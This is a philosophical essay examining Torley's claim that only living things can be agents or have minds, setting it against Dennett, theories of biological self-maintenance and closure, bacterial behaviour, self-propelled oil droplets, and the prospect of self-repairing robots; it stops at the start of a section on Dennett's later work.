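Torley argues in *The Anatomy of a Minimal Mind* that even a robot that made all its own plans would not be alive, as a tree is. In the book, which began as a doctoral thesis in philosophy at the University of Melbourne, he examines cases from viruses to the higher vertebrates to find out what an organism needs to have even the simplest sort of mind. His chapter on machines, *Artificial intelligence*, circulates online without a name or a date, but it defends the book's claim that only organisms can have minds, and its unusual vocabulary matches what Torley wrote under his own name in 2010.

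Torley regards life as the first requirement for a mind, but not a sufficient one. According to *Animal Minds* (2016), an essay on animal intelligence, he credits certain creatures with minimal minds because their inner maps of the world and their patterns of movement have an aboutness of their own. He thinks that Dennett missed the requirement of being alive and that no thermostat or computer meets it.

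### Ends that come from within

Torley's central idea is intrinsic finality. "Finality" is an old word for being directed at an end, and a thing has intrinsic finality if its ends come from its own organization. As Moss and Nicholson (2011) point out, Aristotle founded the systematic study of organisms on this idea. Torley uses two of the causes by which Aristotle explained things. A thing's final cause, or telos, is what it is for, and its formal cause is the organization that makes it the kind of thing it is.

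Edward Feser (2011), a philosopher in the Aristotelian tradition, compares a liana, the kind of vine Tarzan swings on, with a hammock he might make from living lianas. The parts of a liana tend by nature to work together as a vine, but lianas have no natural tendency to work together as a hammock, so Tarzan has to arrange them. Although every part of the hammock is alive, the purpose of holding someone off the ground is Tarzan's, not the hammock's.

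Torley thinks a thermostat is like the hammock, because metal strips and wires don't come together by themselves to keep rooms warm. He calls such a thing an "assemblage" and reserves the word "body" for something whose parts form a true individual.

### The argument in steps

Torley makes his case in continuous prose. Set out as premises and conclusions, it runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent must be a single individual, because we have to credit different actions to the same agent and tell one agent's pursuits from another's. We do this by means of bodies.
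2. Non-living systems are assemblages, not bodies.
3. An agent must have ends of its own. If it has a maker or a master, its ends must be at least potentially separable from theirs. Otherwise it is only a tool.
4. An agent must be the sort of thing that can benefit from what it does.
5. Only intrinsic finality gives a thing ends of this kind.
6. Only living things have intrinsic finality.
7. Therefore, only living things can be agents or have minds.
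8. Therefore, the division between living and non-living things is more fundamental than the division between agents and pseudo-agents.

Torley combines two arguments. If agents need bodies and machines don't have them, then machines can't be agents, and no claim about ends or benefits is needed. Torley considers the argument about ends the deeper one.

The argument about bodies is weak. When twenty chess computers play in a tournament, we can attribute each move to a particular machine, and nobody confuses the winner's pursuits with the loser's, although all twenty are assemblages by Torley's standard. To keep track of who did what, we need only stable boundaries, and living things do not always have clear ones. For example, a grove of aspens can grow from a single root system, and it is hard to say whether the grove is one tree or hundreds.

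The final step also needs more support than Torley gives it. If all agents are alive, life is a broader category than agency. But something can be true of every agent, such as being larger than an atom, without revealing much about agency.

### A talking coffee cup

To show why an agent needs ends of its own, Torley imagines a talking coffee cup that says it wants peace in the Middle East. He asks how you would know that you were talking to the cup and not to somebody controlling it through a hidden device. He concludes that you would have no reason to regard the cup as a genuine agent unless it also had some "selfish" ends and could benefit from satisfying them. To find such ends, you would have to look for the kind of organization that living things have.

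The story is a good warning against taking stated goals at face value, but it concerns what we can know. When a hostage reads out a statement, we may be just as unsure whose demands we are hearing, yet the hostage certainly has goals. Torley says his conclusion about life is absolute and does not merely reflect the limits of our knowledge. The cup example does not establish this, because a thing can have goals even if nobody has any reason to think so.

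Signs of life also wouldn't show whose goals we were hearing. Suppose the voice came from a dog. The dog needs food and benefits from finding it, but the call for peace could still come from someone with a transmitter, speaking through a loudspeaker in the dog's collar. Being alive shows that the dog has some ends, but not that it wants peace. For both the dog and the cup, a more useful test would be to search for the loudspeaker, or to block all outside signals and see whether the conversation continued.

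Torley's phrase "ends of its own" also covers two different ideas. An end can be my own because I adopted it or because achieving it does me good. A doctor who ruins her health fighting an epidemic still has an end of her own in the first sense. The contrast between an agent and a tool only supports the claim that an agent must adopt its ends, but Torley also requires the agent to benefit from them. Dennett's survival robot, which may give up its mission for a different one, could have ends separable from its maker's without benefiting from them.

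Another way to defend the requirement of benefit is to say that if nothing could ever go well or badly for a thing, it is hard to see why it would care which of two outcomes came about. Torley's remarks suggest this argument, but he doesn't develop it. Someone who believes in machine agents could answer that a chess program ranks positions from best to worst although none of them is good for the program, and that acting for a goal takes no more than such ranking. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent has to care about its goals, and the coffee cup example doesn't help decide that.

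### The marks of life

Torley admits that "being alive" is too vague to use as a test. He therefore lists five features to look for and adds a sixth, the master program, which he identifies with Aristotle's formal cause.

- **Basic needs:** there are things that it must have in order to flourish.
- **Internal relations:** new physical properties appear when its parts come together.
- **Dedicated functionality:** everything that the parts can do serves the whole.
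- **Nested hierarchy:** its parts have parts of their own, and the functions at each level support those at the level above.
- **Stability:** the parts can work together for some time to keep the whole in existence.
- **A master program:** something regulates its internal structure and the way its parts interact.

Torley says that a thing with the first five has a telos, and that we can identify its intrinsic ends. He uses several of the five to answer a sceptic who asks whether the wind might be an alien intelligence. Air molecules float freely, have no function in any larger whole and form no hierarchy, so the wind has no body for a mind to belong to.

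Torley counts trees and viruses as alive, and thermostats and present-day computers as not alive. The table compares them mark by mark, which he does not do himself, and takes his wording literally. It also includes an imaginary robot that finds its own energy and makes and fits its own spare parts according to a stored plan of its body.

| Mark | Wall thermostat | Tree | Virus | Chess computer | Self-repairing robot |
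|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | None, unless its owner's needs count | Light, water and minerals | A host cell | Electricity, though only its users seem to gain from it | Energy and raw materials, without which it falls apart |
| Internal relations | Yes, since the bonded metals curl | Yes, since roots, trunk and leaves together draw up water | Yes, since the coat proteins lock into a shell | Yes, since linked transistors can store information | Yes |
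| Dedicated functionality | Mostly | Mostly, though a willow twig can grow into a new tree | Yes | No, if it is a laptop with other uses | Yes, if its builders give it no other work |
| Nested hierarchy | Shallow | Deep | Shallow | Deep | Deep |
| Stability | It lasts, but its parts do nothing to preserve it | Yes | Barely, since the coat protects the genes | Barely, since a fan prevents overheating | Yes |
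| Master program | No | A genome, with a copy in almost every living cell | A genome, which the host cell copies | Software, which does not build or repair the machine | The stored plan and the program that carries it out |

Surprisingly, the curling of a thermostat's bimetallic strip counts as a new physical property, since neither metal would curl on its own. Torley could object that an engineer bonded the metals, but he mentions only the property when he describes the mark.

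The chess computer has a deep hierarchy of transistors, circuits, chips and boards. It lacks dedicated functionality only if it is an ordinary computer. As Dennett mentions, hundreds of different programs can turn a laptop or a supercomputer into a chess player. A machine built only for chess would meet this criterion much better, but nobody would say that limiting a computer to chess brings it closer to being alive.

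Internal relations, dedicated functionality and nested hierarchy all concern how closely a thing's parts fit together, and engineers can make parts fit together very closely. Torley conceded in 2010 that this kind of unity is not enough. The philosopher Michael Sullivan was then arguing with him in a series of blog posts, which Feser (2010) recommended in *Scotism and ID updated*. In one of them, *Nature, Artifacts, Meaning and Providence* (2010), Sullivan quotes Torley as saying that strong bonds hold a crystal's atoms together and that natural objects may resist being taken apart, but that this does not make anything good for them.

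Needs and stability distinguish a tree from a thermostat much better. The thermostat's parts work together to keep the room warm, but if the contact corrodes, none of them cleans it, whereas a tree that loses a branch grows new wood over the wound.

Viruses are awkward for Torley because he counts them as alive although they do little for themselves. The virus in Dennett's quotation from Manfred Eigen contributes a single protein to its own copying, and the infected cell does the rest. Outside a cell, a virus particle neither feeds nor repairs itself. For this reason, many biologists deny that viruses are alive. Torley may be right to include them, but if his standard admits viruses, it will be hard for him to exclude a robot that makes its own spare parts.

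One item on Torley's list is a master program, which he described in 2010 as controlling an organism's parts "from the top down" and compared to a recipe with a meaning. Sullivan replied that words like "program" and "instructions" already imply meaning, so using them assumes what Torley was trying to show. The words also fit the biology badly, because almost every living cell in a tree has its own copy of the genome and no one cell directs the others. The comparison may have seemed natural to Torley, who was a computer programmer for ten years. But computers have programs in the literal sense, so this mark is an odd reason for excluding them.

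### If a machine had every mark

On a literal reading, the self-repairing robot has all six marks. Torley would then have to say either that the robot is alive or that having all six marks is not enough to make something alive.

If Torley says it is alive, his thesis survives but doesn't limit what engineers could make, since they could build an agent by building a living thing out of metal. Some of what he writes allows for this. He applies the description "assemblages without intrinsic ends" to "present-day human-built computers", and his claim that they can never be agents, however well someone programs them, is about their software. A machine constructed differently might still be an agent.

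Torley later argued, in 2010, that the first living thing was itself an artifact, because its form "could only have been made through the application of skill". He then supported intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of an intelligent designer. The Secular Web's *Vincent Torley* now describes him as a skeptical Catholic and a former proponent of intelligent design. *Thomism and ID II* (2010) reports that he also held that intelligent design was compatible with organisms having built-in ends. These views are consistent, but they imply that a thing can have a maker and still have ends of its own. Dennett reached the same conclusion by comparing people with the survival robot, although he thought that natural selection had made people.

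If Torley instead says the robot is not alive, he would have to name what it lacks and explain why an agent needs that. In 2010 he said that a master program governs nutrition, growth and reproduction above all. Reproduction cannot be essential to agency, since mules are agents and are almost always sterile. Growth cannot be essential either, because people remain agents after they stop growing. Nutrition is a stronger candidate because living things use food to rebuild themselves, and Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only self-manufacturing systems can set their own goals. But Torley counts viruses as alive, and they take in no food.

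There is no agreed definition of life that would settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on life says that few things in biology have been discussed more, and calls it frustrating that the discussion has produced so little progress. Torley says that most of the time we can be certain whether something is alive. That is true of trees and thermostats, which we can classify without a definition, but we would need one to classify the robot.

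Some definitions of life would make Torley's thesis true automatically. The philosopher Alexander Pruss suggested in a 2021 blog post that a thing is alive if and only if it has a well-being, meaning that it can be well or badly off. On this definition, only living things can benefit from anything. But we could not find out whether a robot can benefit by checking whether it is alive, because we would have to know whether it can benefit before we could call it alive. Pruss's definition would not help Torley's argument about bodies either, because Pruss wanted an account of life that also covers God and angels, who do not have bodies in the ordinary sense.

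If the meaning of "life" does not settle what can benefit, examples might. Torley pointed out that soil, water and sunlight are good for a plant, but that it makes no sense to call anything good for soil. Sullivan replied, without strongly committing to the point, that people call pollution bad for the Chesapeake Bay, moisture bad for books and acid rain bad for limestone. Torley could answer that the harm is to living things, since damp books are bad for readers and a polluted bay is bad for fish and fishermen. That answer is less convincing for a limestone cliff that nobody has ever seen. But if acid rain is bad for the cliff merely because it wears the cliff away, then everything that can be destroyed has a good of its own, and having one is not evidence of agency.

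A more useful difference is that a plant short of water closes the pores in its leaves, while the cliff does not respond to the rain. This would explain why we find it natural to say that drought is bad for the plant itself. But this explanation depends on what the plant does to keep itself going, and the robot does similar things. Peter Singer takes a stricter view, holding that only beings that can feel have interests. By that standard a tree has none, even if it has all of Torley's marks. Torley cannot simply adopt Singer's view, because he holds that animals without subjective awareness can still have minds.

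### Did Dennett overlook intrinsic ends?

Torley says that Dennett "overlooked the notion of intrinsic finality", but this is not true of *Kinds of Minds*. On the page before he calls thermostats pseudo-agents, Dennett discusses how living bodies are organized and gives this organization Aristotle's name, the "nutritive soul". He explains that it is a principle of organization, "form, not substance", rather than a thing inside the organism, and that all living things need it to regulate and protect themselves. In people it consists of the metabolism, the immune system and other systems of repair, which are far older than nerves. Dennett adds that this organization is not much like a mind.

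A few pages later, Dennett remarks that all real goals ultimately spring from the predicament of "a living, self-protective thing", which is close to what Torley means by intrinsic finality. He writes that seeking one's own good is a fundamental feature of any rational agent, and that even the simplest organisms need switches that respond to what is good for them. He says a rock cannot malfunction because it has not been equipped, well or badly, to further any good.

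Dennett then qualifies the remark about real goals by saying that the intentional stance works, when it does, "whether or not the attributed goals are genuine or natural". He considers this tolerance crucial to understanding how genuine goals could arise. If biologists could use the language of goals only for things that really had them, they could not use it for the ancestors of the first such thing, though those ancestors must have been very similar to it. By taking the stance, biologists can describe a self-copying molecule as trying to replicate and leave open whether it wants anything.

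Torley had less need for such ancestors, at least in 2010, because he believed a skilled maker had produced the first organism. Anyone who thinks life developed gradually out of chemistry needs some way to describe the stages in between, and Torley's division between living and non-living things does not provide one. The disagreement about the earliest stages may be partly about words. Dennett says the first self-copying molecules had a kind of agency but were not alive. Torley, who counts a virus as alive although it is little more than DNA in a protein coat, might say they were alive.

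Torley's complaint is partly right. Dennett distinguishes real goals from merely attributed ones but makes almost no use of the distinction. He places the amoeba and the thermostat in the same class, and does not say what a thing would need for its goals to count as real. Torley does offer a criterion, and it is relevant to whose goal it is, a question the behavioural tests don't settle. He is also right that we can call a thermostat a pseudo-agent without having to say the same of an organism with equally modest abilities, because the organism's behaviour may help keep it alive, while the thermostat gets no benefit from its own.

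Dennett's sentence cannot serve as the missing criterion, because springing ultimately from a living, self-protective thing is not enough to make a goal real. A thermostat's goal has that origin too, in a householder who dislikes being cold. The phrase "living, self-protective" also joins two properties that nearly always occur together in nature, but an engineer might separate them by building a robot that protected and repaired itself without being alive. Dennett doesn't say which of the two gives rise to real goals. Torley's conclusion requires it to be life, but his trees differ from his thermostats most clearly in having needs and working to stay in existence.

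## Self-maintenance as the mark of an agent

Long before Torley, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued that machines have no purposes because they have nothing at stake. In a 1953 essay, reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he accused Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow of confusing having a purpose with serving one. Their example, a self-steering torpedo, serves the purpose of the crew that fires it. The torpedo is destroyed if it hits its target and sinks if it misses, and it has no reason to prefer either outcome.

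Jonas did not think that better sensors or steering would change this. Animals sense and move because they need things, above all food, and they need food because a living body constantly rebuilds itself from outside materials. A feedback machine still exists when it is switched off, but an organism has to keep running to exist. In *Biological Organization*, Bich (2024) explains that organisms consist of soft, short-lived parts such as proteins, which need constant replacement, whereas most artifacts can sit idle for years. Even bacterial spores, the closest to an exception, shut down only partially.

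If Jonas was right, what Torley calls intrinsic finality has a basis in chemistry. Several biologists and philosophers have since tried to say exactly what that basis is.

### Three conditions for an agent

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) describes an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. Few people would dispute this description, and the paper derives three conditions from it.

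The first is individuality, which means the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a pen, a lamp and a computer together as a "workplace", but nothing about them makes them one thing. A robot is a single thing only because somebody bolted its parts together and judges how well the whole performs. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another, and so on forever. This argument resembles Haugeland's point about photocopies and has the same limit. It shows that some agents must define their own boundaries, but not that all must.

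An agent must also be the active source of what happens between it and its environment, a condition that Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence fail too, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in much the same way. Their solution is to ask who changes the terms of the interaction:

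dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver makes such a change when she jumps and goes from solid ground to free fall, even though gravity then causes nearly all of her motion. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable, so Abel and colleagues' point about reference frames applies here too.

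Finally, the system must act according to its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet. A planet doesn't satisfy this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors don't satisfy it either, because although they come from the person's body, they serve none of the person's goals.

The table gives the verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues on five cases. The row for the thermostat is an addition.

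| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does it meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
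| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wall thermostat | No | Arguably, since it switches the boiler | No | No |

The "no" in the last column concerns the event described, so the person with tremors is still an agent when reaching for a glass.

### Parts that rebuild one another

Looking at a cell makes it easier to understand how an individual can mark itself off. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) distinguish processes from constraints. A process is any change in the flow of matter and energy through the system. A constraint acts on a process but stays unchanged for as long as the process takes. A riverbed constrains a river in this sense, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction.

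Constraints wear out over longer periods, and something has to replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints has closure if its members depend on one another in this way and so keep one another in existence. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio made this idea the centre of a general theory of biological autonomy. A much simplified cell shows how it works:

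| Part of the cell | Process it channels | What rebuilds it |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps materials inside and controls what enters | Enzymes that make fatty molecules |
| Enzymes that make fatty molecules | Turn nutrients into material for the membrane | Ribosomes, which assemble proteins |
| Ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins | Other ribosomes, together with the enzyme that copies genes into RNA |
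| Enzyme that copies genes into RNA | Produces the RNA that ribosomes contain and the RNA that guides them | Ribosomes |

No single part of the cell rebuilds all the others, and each part needs the others to last. If the membrane burst, the enzymes would drift apart and soon stop making new membrane. The cell therefore produces its own boundary, and an observer can discover this boundary by finding out which parts rebuild which.

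The thermostat's bimetallic strip is also a constraint, because it directs the current and is unchanged after each heating cycle. But heating the room does not produce the metals the strip is made of. When the contact corrodes, its replacement comes from a factory, so the thermostat's constraints lack closure.

Some non-living things help to maintain themselves. A candle flame, for example, melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, say it is still controversial whether such simple self-organising systems determine themselves in the relevant sense. They allow that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might achieve closure, but consider closure outside biology "highly unlikely".

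Closure may also leave out something that agency requires. A cell could in principle rebuild its parts at a fixed rate and do nothing else. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, therefore argues that purpose rests on an organism's control over its own activities as well as on self-production. His book illustrates the difference with the bacterium *Synechococcus*, which makes food from sunlight and also captures nitrogen. Making food releases oxygen, which poisons the enzyme that captures nitrogen. An internal clock switches the bacterium to the first task by day and the second by night.

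### A bacterium and a thermostat

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn one way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward. When some reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles until it points in a new, random direction. The cell compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often if the concentration has risen. According to *Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023), a cell's detection network has an estimated 8,000 receptors, and its two feedback cycles, which run at different speeds, make this comparison possible.

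Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose a cell swims 20 thousandths of a millimetre per second, and is equally likely to set off up or down the gradient. Its runs last two seconds if the sugar is increasing and one second if it is not. In an average pair of runs, it gains 40 thousandths of a millimetre and loses 20, so it moves towards the sugar at

(40 − 20) / 3 ≈ 7 thousandths of a millimetre per second.

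Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium can detect only a single intensity that rises and falls, so it never registers where the sugar is. Considered only as a control device, it works like a thermostat with a few seconds of memory.

The important difference appears when each of them misses its goal. Suppose the boiler breaks down and the room never reaches 20°C. The contact stays closed, the householder gets cold and the pipes may burst, but the strip and the contact are in no worse condition than in a warm room. If somebody repairs the boiler the following winter, the thermostat will work as before.

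The bacterium swims to find food, which gives it the energy to turn its flagella and the energy and raw materials to replace damaged proteins, including those in its receptors and flagella. If it finds no food, its energy supply falls and it becomes less able to look for more. Eventually it can't maintain its membrane, and it dies.

This also lets us redescribe the thermostat's goal more freely than the bacterium's. If someone connected the thermostat's mechanism to a water tank, a different outcome would count as success, just as a different coin counts as genuine when someone moves a coin detector to Panama, but nobody can make starvation count as success for the bacterium by putting it to a new use.

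Swimming is less closely tied to eating than this suggests. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar will still swim towards it. Defenders of the self-maintenance theory can call swimming towards a useless chemical a mistake, because the cell may go hungry. But the mutants show that the swimming mechanism can operate without responding to what the cell gains from it, which makes it rather like the bimetallic strip. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose metabolism influences how it swims. They leave open how to treat reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism, even when they help it to survive.

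### Agency without cognition

One can accept that a bacterium acts and still doubt that it thinks. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of perception, argued in 2009 for "primitive agency", which requires no perception, belief or consciousness. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, swims by beating its cilia in a coordinated way. Burge counts this as something the whole organism does, unlike digestion, which happens inside it, or drifting, when a current carries it. He holds that such behaviour can succeed or fail by natural norms, which come from what the behaviour does for the organism, even though the organism doesn't know about them.

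Fermín Fulda reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by considering research on "bacterial cognition". People who assume that agency requires cognition must say either that bacteria are mere automata, although they adapt well to their circumstances, or that bacteria think, although they lack the open-ended responses of a thinking creature. Fulda avoids both options by saying that an agent responds to affordances, the opportunities and dangers its surroundings offer it, and can do so without representing them.

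Djedovic (2020) develops this ecological account in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*. An agent has goals, a repertoire of possible actions, and affordances, and it favours the actions that suit its goals in the circumstances. A simple agent responds to what is there, but cognition begins when a creature takes the world to be a certain way, rightly or wrongly, and responds to that.

Torley denies that a machine could be an agent or have a mind, and he treats these as one claim, but this distinction separates them. If Burge and Fulda are right, a bacterium is a genuine agent without a mind. A mind without agency may also be possible. A chess computer does nothing to maintain itself, but it evaluates positions that never occur, which is at least a step towards taking the world to be some way it is not.

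It is also easier for a machine to count as an agent under the ecological account than under the self-maintenance theory. The ecological account's criterion is observable behaviour, so a robot with flexible responses might qualify, unless having goals requires more than behaviour.

### Are organisms natural artifacts?

Dennett had his own account of what makes organisms purposive, and he did not think self-maintenance added much to it. He put this to Evan Thompson, whose book *Mind in Life* (2007) relies on the theory of autopoiesis, or "self-making". The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed this theory of the cell, which influenced all the work on closure. *Reply to Commentaries* (Thompson, 2011) quotes and answers Dennett's criticisms.

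Dennett's most damaging criticism was that autopoiesis was just a more general version of the cell theory and predicted nothing biologists did not already understand. Thompson replied that the cell theory identifies cells as the basic units of life but does not explain how a network of reactions makes itself into an individual. He also listed research guided by the idea, including laboratory work on tiny clusters of soap-like molecules that promote their own formation. This is a fair answer to the charge of uselessness, but it does not show that autopoiesis is what makes something an agent, since a theory can guide good chemistry without settling that question.

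Dennett also objected that a cell's boundary is not always clear. Membranes let some things through, and an organism that enters a cell may be an invader or an ally. Thompson agreed and said he meant a functional boundary, which need not be a skin or a membrane.

Dennett and Thompson disagreed most deeply about the design stance. Dennett held that it works "exactly as well" for organisms as for artifacts. Thompson accepted that biologists may use it, and that one can always treat a system as something that converts inputs into outputs. But he thought that someone who does only this will miss how an organism produces and maintains its own organization, and is not entitled to conclude that organisms are natural artifacts. For example, an engineer can explain the heart as a pump without mentioning that the blood it pumps keeps the heart muscle alive. Dennett could answer that a good engineer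 can notice this too. The design stance allows this observation but does not require it, which is presumably why Dennett saw no need for a new theory and Thompson did.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that biologists who explain purpose by comparing organisms with artifacts have the order of explanation backwards. In 1974, the prominent evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr declared that the problem of purpose had been solved. He thought that an organism pursues goals because natural selection has produced a genetic program that directs it. Nahas replies that a goal has to belong to an agent, and that neither a feedback loop nor a program is enough to make something an agent. To say what a knife is for, we have to mention somebody who wants to cut something. Since explaining an artifact's purpose already requires an agent, we can't use the purposes of artifacts to explain what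 an agent is.

This is a good reason not to treat the thermostat as a small-scale model of an organism. But it does not show that an artifact could never be an agent, because a thing can have its own goals while serving someone else's, as a guide dog does.

### Is this vitalism?

Tying agency to closure, the organization in which a living cell's parts rebuild one another, does not imply vitalism, the old doctrine that a special force animates living things. The suspicion arises because the account makes agency depend on how living cells are organized. But enzymes, membranes and ribosomes obey ordinary chemistry, and a chemist could in principle check which of them rebuild which. Barandiaran and colleagues also refer to simulated and synthetic protocells, very simple cell-like systems in which researchers can study this organization directly.

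A subtler version of the suspicion concerns norms. We can predict from chemistry that a bacterium without food will fall apart, but not that it ought to eat. A candle goes out when the wax is gone, and few people would say that the flame has failed at anything. Jonas answered that an organism's existence is its own goal, since it continues only by doing what is necessary to continue. But that seems equally true of the flame. Bich could reply that a flame, unlike *Synechococcus*, cannot switch between activities according to what it needs, and Barandiaran and colleagues also require regulation. This explains why the bacterium is a better candidate than the flame, but it will not satisfy someone who doubts that any physical arrangement creates an "ought".

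Djedovic concedes that systems theory alone cannot account for the norms involved in agency. He defends them by arguing that biologists cannot do without the language of goals, which is evidence that goals are real. Dennett could accept most of this. He too thought that refusing to speak of beliefs and goals would mean missing real patterns, but he did not limit beliefs and goals to living things.

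### Salmon and smokers

If an agent's norms come from keeping itself in existence, it is hard to explain why so many agents destroy themselves. Pacific salmon stop eating, exhaust themselves swimming upriver, spawn and die. People smoke, go on hunger strike and run into burning buildings. These are plainly actions, and some are admirable.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that habits can also sustain themselves. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river, which deepens its bed as it flows and so flows more readily along it. Repeating a habit similarly strengthens the connections in the brain and muscles that produce it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but a large web of habits that support one another can amount to an identity, with its own conditions for holding together. On this view, a smoker lighting a cigarette acts according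 to the norms of a habit even though smoking harms the lungs, and a hunger striker may maintain a way of being a person even though the strike harms the body.

Nahas says instead that an agent pursues a way of life, by which he means how its many activities fit together over its whole life cycle. Spawning and dying are as much a part of a salmon's way of life as feeding is.

Both replies succeed, but each weakens the case against counting machines as agents. If a web of habits can support norms without serving metabolism, a robot might develop such a web, and Barandiaran and colleagues describe this as an opportunity for robotics. And if agents pursue ways of life, we need a further reason to think only things that rebuild themselves can have a way of life. Similarly, Nahas finds that theories based on self-maintenance explain what makes purpose physically possible but take too narrow a view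 of what organisms pursue. He thinks the ecological account describes those pursuits well but risks leaving it unclear which systems it applies to.

### Droplets that solve mazes

Droplets of oil can do several of the things that make bacteria look like agents. Martin Hanczyc and others put nitrobenzene oil containing a chemical fuel into strongly alkaline water. The fuel reacts with the water at the droplet's surface, which makes the surface tension uneven. The resulting flow inside the droplet drives it forward and keeps bringing fresh fuel to the surface. The droplet follows a gradient of acidity and avoids its own trails of waste. Droplets of this sort can also find the shortest way through a maze if someone puts an attracting chemical at the exit.

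Brancazio and Meyer deny that this is cognition, because the behaviour serves no need of the droplet's. The chemical at the end of the maze is not food, and the gradient alone determines which way the droplet goes. They compare the droplet with a slime mould, a single-celled organism that also avoids its own trails. This saves the slime mould the energy of searching the same ground twice, but it will cross its trails when no unexplored ground is left, a flexibility the droplets lack.

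Matthew Egbert proposes that these droplets may be minimal agents that act to satisfy their own needs. He suggests considering the reaction on the droplet's surface together with the flow and movement it causes. The reaction runs faster in more alkaline water and moves the droplet towards such water, so it tends to bring about conditions that favour it. Brancazio and Meyer reply that any benefit is accidental, because the movement comes from events at the surface and the system as a whole does not regulate it.

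It is doubtful that the droplet can be excluded just because its behaviour is "accidental". When the ancestors of bacteria first moved towards food, that was presumably an accident too, and selection preserved it. If the droplet is not an agent only because its behaviour has no such history, then Swampman is not an agent either. The absence of regulation is a better reason for excluding the droplet. Faster reactions also use up the fuel sooner, so it isn't obvious that alkaline water is good for the droplet. The droplets do show that following gradients and finding the way through mazes cannot be enough for genuine agency on any theory that requires self-maintenance.

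### Could someone build a self-maintaining machine?

Today's thermostats and chess computers clearly fail the self-maintenance test. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger extends this conclusion to everything that runs on an algorithm, for three reasons. First, organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas someone outside an algorithm supplies both its target and the computational world in which it operates. Second, the symbolic and the physical are inseparable in an organism, since the molecules that carry information are also working parts of the body, but engineers isolate software from hardware as completely as they can. Third, organisms live in a "large world" of ill-defined problems, while an algorithm works in a "small world" where somebody has already defined what could matter.

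These differences between a cell and a program are real, but they concern how engineers build computers, and Jaeger concludes that agency is extremely unlikely within the present algorithmic approach. A machine that controlled the repair of its own circuits would have less separation between software and hardware. A robot that had to find its own materials would face many ill-defined problems, although Jaeger would doubt that an algorithm could recognise them as such.

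Researchers in artificial life, who try to create lifelike systems, have approached self-maintenance in two ways. Chemists make protocells and self-producing clusters of molecules. If they make a complete cell, it will be an artifact that is also alive. Programmers simulate self-producing cells. Egbert and Di Paolo complained in 2009 that most simulated cells lived in surroundings where they could survive without doing anything. It is also unclear what a simulated cell maintains, because the computer's memory chips do not decay when the cell on the screen falls apart.

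A robot would have to maintain something physical. Many robotic vacuum cleaners already return to a charging station when their batteries run low, and one that fails to get there stops. This gives it a need of sorts, but a small one, since someone could charge it a year later and it would work again. Suppose that it made and fitted its own spare parts, like the robot with all six of Torley's marks, and that these wore out within days and it also had to rebuild the tools it made them with. It would not have to make everything, since no organism does. People, for example, cannot make their own vitamin C. But at some point its working parts would depend on one another as a cell's do, and a missed charge would begin to destroy it.

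The three conditions do not exclude such a machine. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and Mossio and Bich's "highly unlikely" does not mean impossible. The self-maintenance test therefore excludes artifacts built like today's, but it does not exclude a machine just because someone made it.

Even if the robot passed the test, only some of its goals would be its own. It would have a stake in reaching the charger and repairing its tools, but the clean floor would still be its owner's concern, much as a ploughed field is the farmer's concern and not the horse's. If the owner supplied electricity only when the floor was clean, the robot would need to clean to keep running, and cleaning would then serve its own ends as well as the owner's.

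## Needs and vulnerability in Dennett's later work

Dennett also came to think that it matters whether a system has anything at stake, though he looked for the stakes inside the brain. When the website Edge asked scientists and philosophers what they had changed their minds about, Dennett (2008) answered in *Competition in the brain* that he had misjudged the parts that make up minds.

In 1978 Dennett explained how mindless parts could make up a mind. He replaced the homunculus, the little man we are tempted to imagine doing all the understanding in our heads, with a committee of less clever homunculi, each with a narrower job. He then replaced each of those with a committee of still duller ones, until the dullest only had to add or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Thirty years later he still thought this was basically right, but he regretted the words "committee" and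 "machine". Brains are less orderly than committees, and a neuron is a very different machine from an adding circuit because it needs things. He decided that he had stopped dividing homunculi at least one step too early.

### Parts that have to earn a living

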